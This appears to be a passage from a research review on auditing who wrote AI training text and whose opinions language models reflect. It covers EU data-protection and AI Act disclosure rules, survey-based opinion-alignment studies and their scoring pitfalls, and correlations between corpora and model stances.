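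In the most defensible design, researchers would survey a sample of authors, use the answers to measure a tool's errors for each group, publish only corrected totals, and delete the labels. This would work for academic papers, but for unsigned web pages it would at best show how many have no identifiable author.

### What EU data protection law permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to information about an identifiable person, even when the text containing it is public. Web corpora usually keep each page's address, so many of their authors are identifiable even when the text is unsigned.

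Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. It doesn't cover gender, age or country of residence. A researcher therefore needs an exception to the ban to estimate the share of Muslims among named authors, but not to estimate the share of women. Either way, the researcher needs a lawful basis and must meet the GDPR's other duties, such as keeping data accurate and collecting no more than necessary.

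Three exceptions matter most for audits of text:

- The person has given explicit consent, as survey volunteers can.
- The person has "manifestly made public" the information, as when a site owner writes on an "about" page that she is a Buddhist.
- The processing is necessary for research or statistics, under an EU or national law that is proportionate and includes safeguards. What a university may do therefore depends partly on its country.

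Article 9 of the GDPR bans most processing of sensitive data, such as ethnicity and sexual orientation, and the ban can cover inferred data. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that made officials' declarations of interests public, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that the ban covers such indirect disclosure. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. Zaman and Garimella repeat two legal scholars' argument that the GDPR gives people almost no protection against inferred data, which is too pessimistic for the traits in Article 9. An auditor who guesses authors' ethnicity from their surnames therefore can't assume that guesses, even wrong ones, are exempt.

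A total for a large group isn't personal data, but a researcher who calculates it by labelling identifiable authors one at a time has still processed personal data, even if they report only the total.

Removing names is not enough to make text anonymous. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, which explains the regulation's scope, text is anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Traits like those inferred in the chat study don't always identify someone, as when a user is probably a young Brazilian man. However, European regulators' guidance on anonymisation treats inferring traits as a separate risk.

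As passed in 2024, the EU's AI Act included an exception that let developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover outsiders auditing a web corpus.

### The AI Act's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act also requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies have to fill in. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever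 is higher.

Two boxes on the form concern the people behind the text. In the first, a company describes characteristics such as "national/regional or demographic specificities", but only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give. In the second, it describes the content its own crawlers collected, including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. A company that has never tried to find out who wrote its corpus can presumably leave the first box nearly empty. That is frustrating for auditors, but a stricter rule might have led companies to profile millions of writers.

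The Commission requires companies to list the top 10% of the website domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Outside auditors could use these lists to look for state media or count newspapers by country without profiling individual authors.

Other parts of the form are too vague for this purpose. Developers report text size in one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both C4 and the far larger Olmo 3 mix. The Commission doesn't require the exact mix of sources because, it says, this could reveal trade secrets. Open Future had proposed precise figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the use of broad ranges instead. Developers also have to disclose very little about their quality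 filters, so readers of the form couldn't tell whether a filter favours correspondents over home inspectors. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the EU and Californian rules leave the practices and reasoning behind a dataset hidden.

The summaries for three recent models give an idea of what companies actually disclose.

| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Apertus 1.5 (Swiss National AI Institute) |
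|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
| Languages | "Strong English coverage", no shares | Seven named as examples, no shares | More than 1,000, in proportion to their presence on the web |
| Authors' demographics | None | None | None |
| Sources of web text | Common Crawl and kinds of website | Common Crawl and kinds of website | Named public datasets |

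OpenAI says its corpus "aims to provide" broad geographic and linguistic coverage, which is a goal rather than a measurement. Anthropic omits the form's row for the first demographic description. When asked to list domains, Anthropic mentions technical documentation, reference sites and mathematics sites, and adds that the crawled sites include .com, .org and .net addresses, which almost any large crawl would include.

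The Apertus summary contains no more information about authors than the other two, but this matters much less because Apertus's developers name the datasets and publish much of the code for preparing them. An outsider can therefore download the text and run any of the audits described in earlier sections.

AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, has been collecting and grading the summaries. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. Five days later, AIAL reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had named the specific websites it crawled. Most companies that used Common Crawl also hadn't specified which releases they used. Some summaries were so hard to find that AIAL came across them by accident.

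By early December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that the group believed should have one. The group had graded 64 of the summaries. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Apertus 1.5 a B+ and an A+. The grades are one group's judgement, and its list of missing summaries is preliminary, but anyone can open the OpenAI and Anthropic documents and confirm that they lack domain lists.

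Enforcement has begun, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests cover cybersecurity, safety and copyright. AIAL, citing other Euractiv reporting, says the office is also investigating the summaries. Copyright holders want the domain lists as much as auditors do, so a copyright dispute may well get the lists published.

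Even if companies filled in the forms better, the forms might achieve less than their supporters hope. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosure rules for AI to nutrition labels on food, and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. A full domain list would let outsiders estimate which publishers and countries a company's crawler favoured, but it would not cover text the company took from Common Crawl or show how often the company repeated each site's pages in training.

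## Comparing models' survey answers with those of human populations

Researchers can measure opinion alignment, the match between a model's poll answers and a human group's, without seeing the model's training text. They can therefore test commercial models as well as open ones, even though companies disclose very little about who wrote that text. The human answers come from pollsters, who have asked people about guns, God and trust in strangers for decades and publish the results by age, income, religion and country.

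### Scoring a model against a group

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set out the procedure that many later studies adapt. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. They showed a model each question with lettered options, followed by "Answer:", and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next token. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. They then compared this answer distribution with the share of a human group that chose each option.

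One survey question is how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. An OpenAI model prompted to answer as a Democrat gave about 55% to "a great deal", 45% to "a fair amount", and almost nothing to "not too much" or "not at all". Suppose a human group splits 40/30/20/10 across these options. To compare the two, one keeps a running total of each set of shares, starting from the first option, and takes the gap between the totals at each option.

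| | First option | First or second | First, second or third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Group | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Gap | 15 points | 30 points | 10 points |

The gaps add up to 55 points, or 0.55. This sum is the Wasserstein distance (WD), the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, if moving the whole distribution by one option counts as 1. Its largest possible value is one less than the number of options, N. The OpinionQA score is therefore:

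score = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

For this question the score is 1 − 0.55/3, or 0.82. A score of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means the model and the group are at opposite ends of the scale.

The Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. Many other measures would give both models the same score.

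The score compares two different kinds of number, the share of a group's members who chose an option and the probability that a model will produce that option's letter.

### The studies of 2023

Santurkar and colleagues compared the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. Each group's answers were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. Most of the models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change.

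The base models were closest to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of answers, were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The newest of them typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer to a question, such as approving of Joe Biden. Its answers matched the typical liberal's opinions but didn't reflect the disagreement among liberals. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning doesn't always shift a model's opinions.

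All nine models poorly matched the answers of some groups, including widowed people, those aged 65 and over, and those who often attend religious services. When the team prompted the models to answer as members of a given group, most came somewhat closer to that group's answers, but they still matched some groups better than others.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. The survey's latest wave covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, using a similarity measure that ignores the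 order of the answer options.

The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also far more concentrated on one option than those of any population. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model assigned the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Unlike Santurkar and colleagues, the researchers found that the amount of human-feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

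The researchers then asked the model how someone from a given country would respond. The model's answers moved closer to that country's, partly through stereotypes. On sex between unmarried adults, the model's probability for "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9% when it answered as a Russian. About 31% of actual Russians gave that answer, the same share as Americans.

In the third of these studies, *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models World Values Survey questions, 1,000 times each. For each country, they correlated the model's answers with people's average answers across 262 items. A high correlation means that the model and the country tend to score high and low on the same items.

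Atari and colleagues compared these correlations with an existing measure of each country's cultural distance from the United States. Across 49 countries the correlation was −0.70, so the further a country was from American culture, the less the model tended to resemble its people. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of people in countries including Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Atari and colleagues describe the model as "WEIRD", psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They also note that on some dimensions its answers were unlike any country's.

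The updated version of *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024. All five expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

### Current models across and within countries

Country averages hide large differences within countries, since a retired Bulgarian farmer and a software engineer in Sofia may have little in common. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared models with 50,116 individual respondents to the 2023–24 European Social Survey, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. They tested ten models and settings from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4.

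The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. To score how closely a respondent's answers matched a model's, they divided the gap between the two answers to each question by the number of points on the scale, subtracted the result from 1, and averaged over the questions. If a respondent answers 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, which has 11 points, and the model answers 7, the score for that question is 1 − 4/11, or 0.64.

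The models were closest to people in Scandinavia and central Europe, and furthest from people in some Balkan and Baltic countries. Within countries, the models were closer to people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. The table gives the average gap between some pairs of groups.

| Groups compared (closer group first) | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
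| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference between Swedes and Bulgarians is about one point per question, and that between women and men is about a tenth of a point. Wightman and colleagues suspect that a few topics cause much of the gap between religious and non-religious people. Most models either refuse the questions about gay and lesbian people or answer in favour of equal rights, so their responses differ from those of people with traditional views.

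Differences between countries in how closely people's answers match the models' hardly shrank when the team reweighted respondents to give every country a similar mix of age, education, religion and other traits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. Sweden's larger share of graduates and smaller share of religious people therefore probably explain little of why Swedes match the models.

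The team also measured how well country and personal traits predict a respondent's score. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation, depending on the model, which was at least as much as 15 personal traits explained together. Country and traits combined explained 28% to 43%.

This result depends on what counts as a value. The survey includes 21 descriptions of imaginary people with various outlooks, and respondents say how similar they are to each one. On these abstract items, country mattered much less for most of the models. Answers to broader questions, such as those on European unification, may partly reflect a country's current politics and media. Much of the "cultural" gap that a study reports may therefore come from its choice of questions.

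Results from the World Values Survey are similar outside Europe. In July 2026 The Economist tested 25 models on the survey, and Why Evolution Is True's blog post *More biases of AI models* (2026) reproduces much of the article. Most of the models were more secular and valued personal freedom more than the people of nearly any country. The investor Tunguz points out that two of the models that valued personal freedom most were close together when the results were mapped, although Google made one and the Chinese company Alibaba made the other.

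The magazine also gave the models questions from a poll of American voters. Nearly all fell on the Democratic side. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was closer to the centre on economics but as liberal as the rest on social questions. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model.

### How random answers can look like agreement

All of these comparisons assume that a model's choice of option depends on what the options mean. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this assumption on 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It used 25 questions on subjects like sex, health insurance and income from a large US Census Bureau survey.

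"Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models" found that every model tested favoured whichever answer was labelled A, and many of the smaller ones chose it nearly every time. Swapping the order of the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's responses from mostly male to mostly female.

To remove this bias, the team put the answer options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. Base models then gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. For example, they gave "male" and "female" about a 50% chance each, which is close to the census, but they also gave about a 50% chance to having given birth in the past year, which is true of very few people. Tuned models' answers varied more between questions but weren't consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, whose answers were the most similar to people's,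 was closer to the census than to random answers on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that answers at random scores higher against groups whose answers are more evenly split. On a four-option question, such a model gives each option 25%. If a group splits 30/25/25/20, its cumulative percentages differ from the model's by 5 points at each of the three steps between options, so the distance is 0.15 and the OpinionQA score is 1 − 0.15/3, or 0.95. If a group splits 40/30/20/10, the differences are 15, 20 and 15 points, and the score is 0.83.

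| How the group splits | Score of a model that answers at random |
|---|---|
| 30/25/25/20 | 0.95 |
| 40/30/20/10 | 0.83 |
| 10/20/30/40 | 0.83 |
| 70/20/7/3 | 0.64 |

A researcher who saw only the scores would conclude that the model represents the first group best and the last group worst, though the model has no opinion. It also gets the same score against the second and third groups, which have opposite views.

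Agreeing with a group can lower a model's OpinionQA score. The model in the gun example leaned the same way as the 40/30/20/10 group but scored 0.82 against it, slightly less than a random model. A model that always gave the group's most popular answer would score 0.67.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated their tests on the opinion polls that Santurkar and Durmus had used, and again models tended to be closest to the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In the American polls, these were moderates among political groups, people on low incomes among income groups, and Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues had found the same groups closest to base models. Widowed people and those aged 65 and over, whom the models matched poorly, had the least even answers of any marital-status or age group.

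Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models resembled the same groups because the models had all learned from similar pools of internet writers. The even spread of those groups' answers explains the result equally well, without any assumption about who wrote the corpus.

This objection is very strong against the findings about base models but weaker against some others. A model can hardly be expected to have a sex or an income, so random answers to census questions are little evidence of whether it has consistent opinions on immigration. A tuned model that assigns one option a probability of 99% isn't answering at random, although it may still be favouring the option's letter rather than its content. The objection also applies less to the correlation that Atari and colleagues found, which depends on how average answers vary from item to item. Random answers don't vary in this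 way, provided that all the items use the same scale.

Recent models mostly give definite answers, but ranking them by overall score still means little, because a model can avoid low scores by choosing the middle of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 is never more than five points from anyone's answer, so it never scores below 0.55 on Wightman and colleagues' measure, while a model that answers 10 can score as low as 0.09. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large had the highest overall scores in their study, 0.75 and 0.71, and the researchers single out both for often choosing the middle of the scale.

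The team calculated how a model that always chose the midpoint would score with each group, and checked whether some groups choose more extreme answers than others. They concluded that this does not explain their main findings, though it may contribute to some of the gaps, especially for those two models.

### Unstable answers across prompts and languages

People's answers also depend on how a pollster words a question, and survey researchers know many of these effects. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) tested models on Pew questions with changes known to shift people's answers, such as reversing the order of the options. It also tested changes that don't push people toward a particular answer, such as scrambling the letters inside words. The models generally didn't react as people do, so pollsters can't simply apply their usual corrections for wording to models.

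The results also depend on how researchers extract a model's answers. As a shortcut, they often take only the most probable answer, which turns a 55/45 split into 100/0. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that this gives inaccurate estimates of both a model's average agreement with people and the spread of its answers.

The same study found that the relations between a model's answers were simpler and more predictable than in American survey data, with especially uniform answers about national pride and cultural identity. A score that compares answers one question at a time can't show this difference. Suppose half of a group wants both stricter gun laws and higher taxes, and the other half wants neither. A model that answers each question by coin toss matches the group's level of support for each policy, but it supports both policies only a quarter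 of the time, while half of the group does. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) warns against taking a high score on one such measure for genuine alignment.

When Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, the model's answers didn't become most similar to those of people who speak those languages. In Russian, for example, its answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements in several languages with two large values surveys. Its answers varied with the language, but the variation didn't reproduce the differences between countries, and the model's judgements were still closest to those of WEIRD countries.

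Language is therefore a poor stand-in for nationality in these tests. It still affects the answers, so an English-only study can't show how a model responds to users in other languages. Wightman and colleagues asked each question only in English and with one wording, and acknowledge both as limitations.

Refusals make models harder to compare. In the European study, Mistral Large refused or gave an invalid answer 0.8% of the time, compared with 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. The team kept only the questions that all the models had answered, which removed eight, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out some of the questions on which people might most want to know a model's position.

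### Better ways of asking

Researchers have answered these objections partly by repeating the test in other forms. Santurkar and colleagues had already tried different prompts and answer orders, and reported that their results held. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues agree that the link with evenly spread answers appears with or without reordering, so a finding can stay the same when the answers are reordered and still be an artefact of the score. A better check would also compare the model with one that answers at random and one that always picks the middle option.

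A paraphrase check tests whether a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Wightman and colleagues didn't run one, but they cite Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), who found models relatively consistent on similar questions about values. Consistency rules out random answering but not a steady habit, such as agreeing with whatever statement the question contains.

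Asking a model the same question many times shows how consistent its answer is. In the European study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time to 77% of the questions it answered, while DeepSeek V4 did so for only 15%. On average, DeepSeek V4's answer differed from its most common one in about 5 of 20 attempts. Summarising such a model by one answer hides much of this variation, although the team reports that its main findings held when it allowed for it.

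At least one recent study did not repeat its questions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for 13 combinations of language and country. It reports 21,008 responses from 16 pairings of model and prompt, which works out to one response per question in each condition.

However, asking one model a question 20 times is not equivalent to polling 20 people. The model might answer "agree" 12 times, but how much its answers vary depends partly on settings that the developer or researcher chooses.

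The answer letter a model is most likely to produce first doesn't always match the answer it gives when it can write in full, so Wightman and colleagues let the models reply freely and extracted the number afterwards. In a hand-checked sample of 127 of the less straightforward replies, the extracted number was correct 97.6% of the time. The models still had to place themselves on a scale, which few users would ask them to do.

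*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, describes a more realistic test carried out before Sweden's 2026 election. Researchers led by the university gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 political issues. The models produced just over 148,000 texts. The team classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models favoured no single party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

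This is compatible with The Economist's finding that most models resemble American Democrats, because the Swedish centre is a different reference point. It also suggests that a model forced to pick an option may look more partisan than one writing an article. But the Swedish study compared models with parties, so it can't show which voters the models resemble.

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 conversations with users and placed the values in Claude's replies on four scales, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour. Using real conversations avoids artificial questions but prevents a comparison with human populations, because nobody has a record of how Swedes or Bulgarians would have advised the same users.

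### Why a match doesn't identify the authors

Even a perfect survey would show only that a model's answers resemble a group's, not why. Atari and colleagues think that the WEIRD pattern is "most likely" due to training text by WEIRD authors, but they tested a finished model without varying its training text. In their data, a country's similarity to the model correlated at 0.85 with both income per person and an index of human development, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. People in rich countries write more of the web, but these countries also tend to have more schooling and weaker religious traditions, and some are home to the companies that decide how a model should answer. A correlation across countries can't separate these explanations.

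The people who rate a model's answers could also explain why its opinions match those of certain groups. The raters for the model that Durmus and colleagues tested were mostly North American, and many of the people whose opinions it resembled were also North American. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models were similar to the workers who helped tune them.

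One result from the European study fits poorly with the idea that models simply match the people who write the most. Respondents who spent the most time online gave answers among the closest to the models', as expected if they wrote more of the training text. But people who spent little or no time online were also closer than average, and they can't have written much of the web. Their answers presumably resemble the models' for some other reason.

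A model can also learn a population's opinions from text that the population didn't write. For example, it could learn what Ethiopians think about religion from an American professor's summary of the World Values Survey. Wightman and colleagues avoided that survey partly because its questions and results have probably been in training text for years.

Testing a model trained on unusual text comes closer to showing that the corpus affects a model's answers. The Economist included Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, in its comparison. According to the article, as quoted on the website Why Evolution Is True, Talkie answered that God is extremely important and that it is "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". These answers fit its corpus well. But Talkie probably differs from modern chatbots in other ways too, and isolating the effect of the text would require an experiment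 that changes only the text.

Even if training text did cause a model's answers to match a group's, that group may not have written the text. For example, the London press officer's article could nudge a model towards the minister's view of export quotas, even though the charity that published the article rejects that view.

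## Comparing a model's answers with its own training text

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can score the text and the model's answers on the same issues and check whether the two agree. Opinion polls can't show where the answers come from, because they don't measure the training text.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

The broadest study of this kind on politics is *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues first posted in 2025 and have since revised. It covers Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, a research model trained on the Pile. The team chose them because their training datasets don't overlap, although they all include pages from Common Crawl.

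Classifying every document would have cost too much, so the team drew random samples while reading through each corpus once. For most corpora, its program kept the first 200,000 documents. After that, document number i replaced a random member of the sample with probability 200,000/i. This method, called reservoir sampling, gives every document the same chance of ending up in the sample. The sample for Olmo 3's main corpus was 500,000 documents. The team left out code, mathematics and text in other languages.

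Two open models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If one label was neutral and the other was left or right, the document got the left or right label. If one was left and the other right, the document got Gemma's label. The instructions defined left and right in American terms, with "death tax" as a sign of the right and "estate tax" as a sign of the left.

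| Text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3, the selected material that followed) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3's sample answers (post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3's pairs of better and worse answers (post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

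About 94% of the pretraining text had no political leaning that the classifier could detect. In the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere.

The classifier's known errors suggest that the true ratios are higher. On 2,923 American news articles labelled by people, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of web documents, it found 89% of the right-leaning ones and 81% of the left-leaning ones. The web test left out neutral documents, so it didn't measure how often the classifier flags them by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 2% of Dolma 3's neutral documents, about a third of the documents it flagged would be neutral.

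As a check, the team matched the web addresses of flagged documents against a list of 94 American news outlets. Between 80% and 86% of the matches came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left, so a corpus that drew equally on all of them would give nearly the same result. The exact ratios are less reliable than the direction of the skew, which is probably right because it appears in every corpus and the classifier tends to miss left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

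### From leaning to stance

A count of left-leaning documents doesn't show what they support. The team therefore had GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, and gave each corpus a stance score on each policy:

stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the Pile sample, 971 documents supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, so the score is 524/1,418, or 0.37. A score of 1 would mean that every document with a view supported the policy. The published counts give these scores for two of the corpora:

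| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
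| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

On 200 documents that two people had labelled, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 78% precision (the share of its labels that were right) and 84% recall (the share of true cases it found). It did worst on law and order, with a precision of 69%.

The team measured the models' stances using 239 statements, such as one proposing free childcare, from European websites that help voters choose a party. It put each statement to the models in six wordings, including a negated one, with 12 different instructions and 30 repetitions, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. It averaged the answers to give each model a score between −1 and 1 on each policy, then correlated these scores with those of the model's own training text.

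For Olmo 3's base model, the correlation was 0.92 with Dolma 3 and 0.91 with Dolmino 3. Later versions of Olmo 3 correlated at 0.96 with the sample answers and 0.93 with the answer pairs they were trained on. Falcon 2 correlated with RefinedWeb at 0.88. Pythia's correlation with the Pile was 0.66, which was not statistically significant. The team attributes this to the many invalid answers Pythia gave. The six correlations averaged 0.88.

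### What eight issues can show

Each of these correlations is calculated from eight points, one per policy. With so few points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and even a high correlation is imprecise. The 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2 and −0.09 to 0.93 for Pythia.

More data would narrow those intervals but wouldn't fix a worse problem, which is that the corpora are so alike. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile at 0.997. A model that matches one of them will match the others too, whether or not it trained on them. If a model correlates with one corpus at a, and that corpus correlates with a second at b, the model's correlation with the second must lie in this range:

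ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For Falcon 2, a is 0.88 and b is 0.997, so the correlation between its answers and the Pile must be between 0.84 and 0.91. Pythia's correlation is 0.66, even though Pythia was trained on the Pile and Falcon 2 was not. On these numbers, the Pile predicts Falcon 2's answers better than Pythia's.

The choice of policies also inflates the correlations. Four of the eight policies are left-wing and four are right-wing, and both corpora in the table have positive scores on all the left-wing ones and negative scores on all the right-wing ones. A model that scored 0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon 2 does, even though its answers contain no information about how the text treats any particular issue. So the correlation mostly reflects that the text and the model both lean left.

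A stricter test would score all eight policies in the left-wing direction and check whether a model leans further left on the issues where its corpus does. Ceron and colleagues make one such comparison, finding that law and order has the weakest stance in both the text and the answers. Migration fits less well, because RefinedWeb and the Pile are even more evenly balanced on it than on law and order, but the answers from every model except Pythia oppose restricting it.

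GPT-5.4 mini may also share the leanings of the models being compared with the text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated an experiment in which people had judged whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral. Naming the party behind a statement had affected people's judgements only for extreme parties, but it affected language models' judgements even for centre-left and centre-right ones. If GPT-5.4 mini misreads ambiguous documents in the direction that language models generally favour, the text will look more like the models than it is.

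Despite these limits, the comparison gives some evidence that training text shapes the models' politics. If the corpora had leaned right while the models leaned left, training text would be a poor explanation, and that didn't happen. Olmo 3's base model also leaned the same way as its later versions, so post-training can't be the only source of the lean. However, more than half of the material in Dolmino 3 is synthetic, so some of the lean may come from other language models rather than from people on the web. Ceron and colleagues also state that their correlations don't establish that changing the text would change the model.

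A corpus that took the opposite stance on every policy would be much more informative. It would oppose environmental protection and welfare, for example, as strongly as the Pile supports them. If models get their stances from their training text, a model trained on this corpus should correlate with it at perhaps 0.9 and with the Pile at about −0.9. If the model still supported welfare, that support would have to come from something else, perhaps the way the researchers worded their questions. No corpus in the study comes close to this, and another filtered crawl of the same web is unlikely to. Someone would have to build one, and the experiments in the next section take that approach.

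### Thirty-two Supreme Court cases

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) used more issues and added public opinion as a rival explanation. It started from a survey in which at least 1,500 Americans per case gave their views on 32 US Supreme Court decisions, on subjects including abortion, gun control and the death penalty. In one case, about whether states could ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats sided with the court.

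The team put the same questions to eight models, 30 times each. It then searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection" and the names of the parties. In Dolma, the corpus of the first Olmo model, the search found between 57 and 2,005 usable documents per case. Meta's Llama 3 70B rated how strongly each document supported the court's decision on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team took the average rating as the corpus's position. On a small sample, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human reader's.

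The answers of two versions of Olmo correlated with Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57, both highly significant. Neither version's answers correlated significantly with public opinion. The team compared the two relationships using the Williams test, which accounts for both correlations involving the same model. Olmo's answers correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with public opinion, and so did GPT-4o's.

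The results for other models were less clear. Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, the nearest open equivalent of its training text, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. T0, a model related to C4, correlated significantly only with the public. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't correlate significantly with any of the corpora associated with it.

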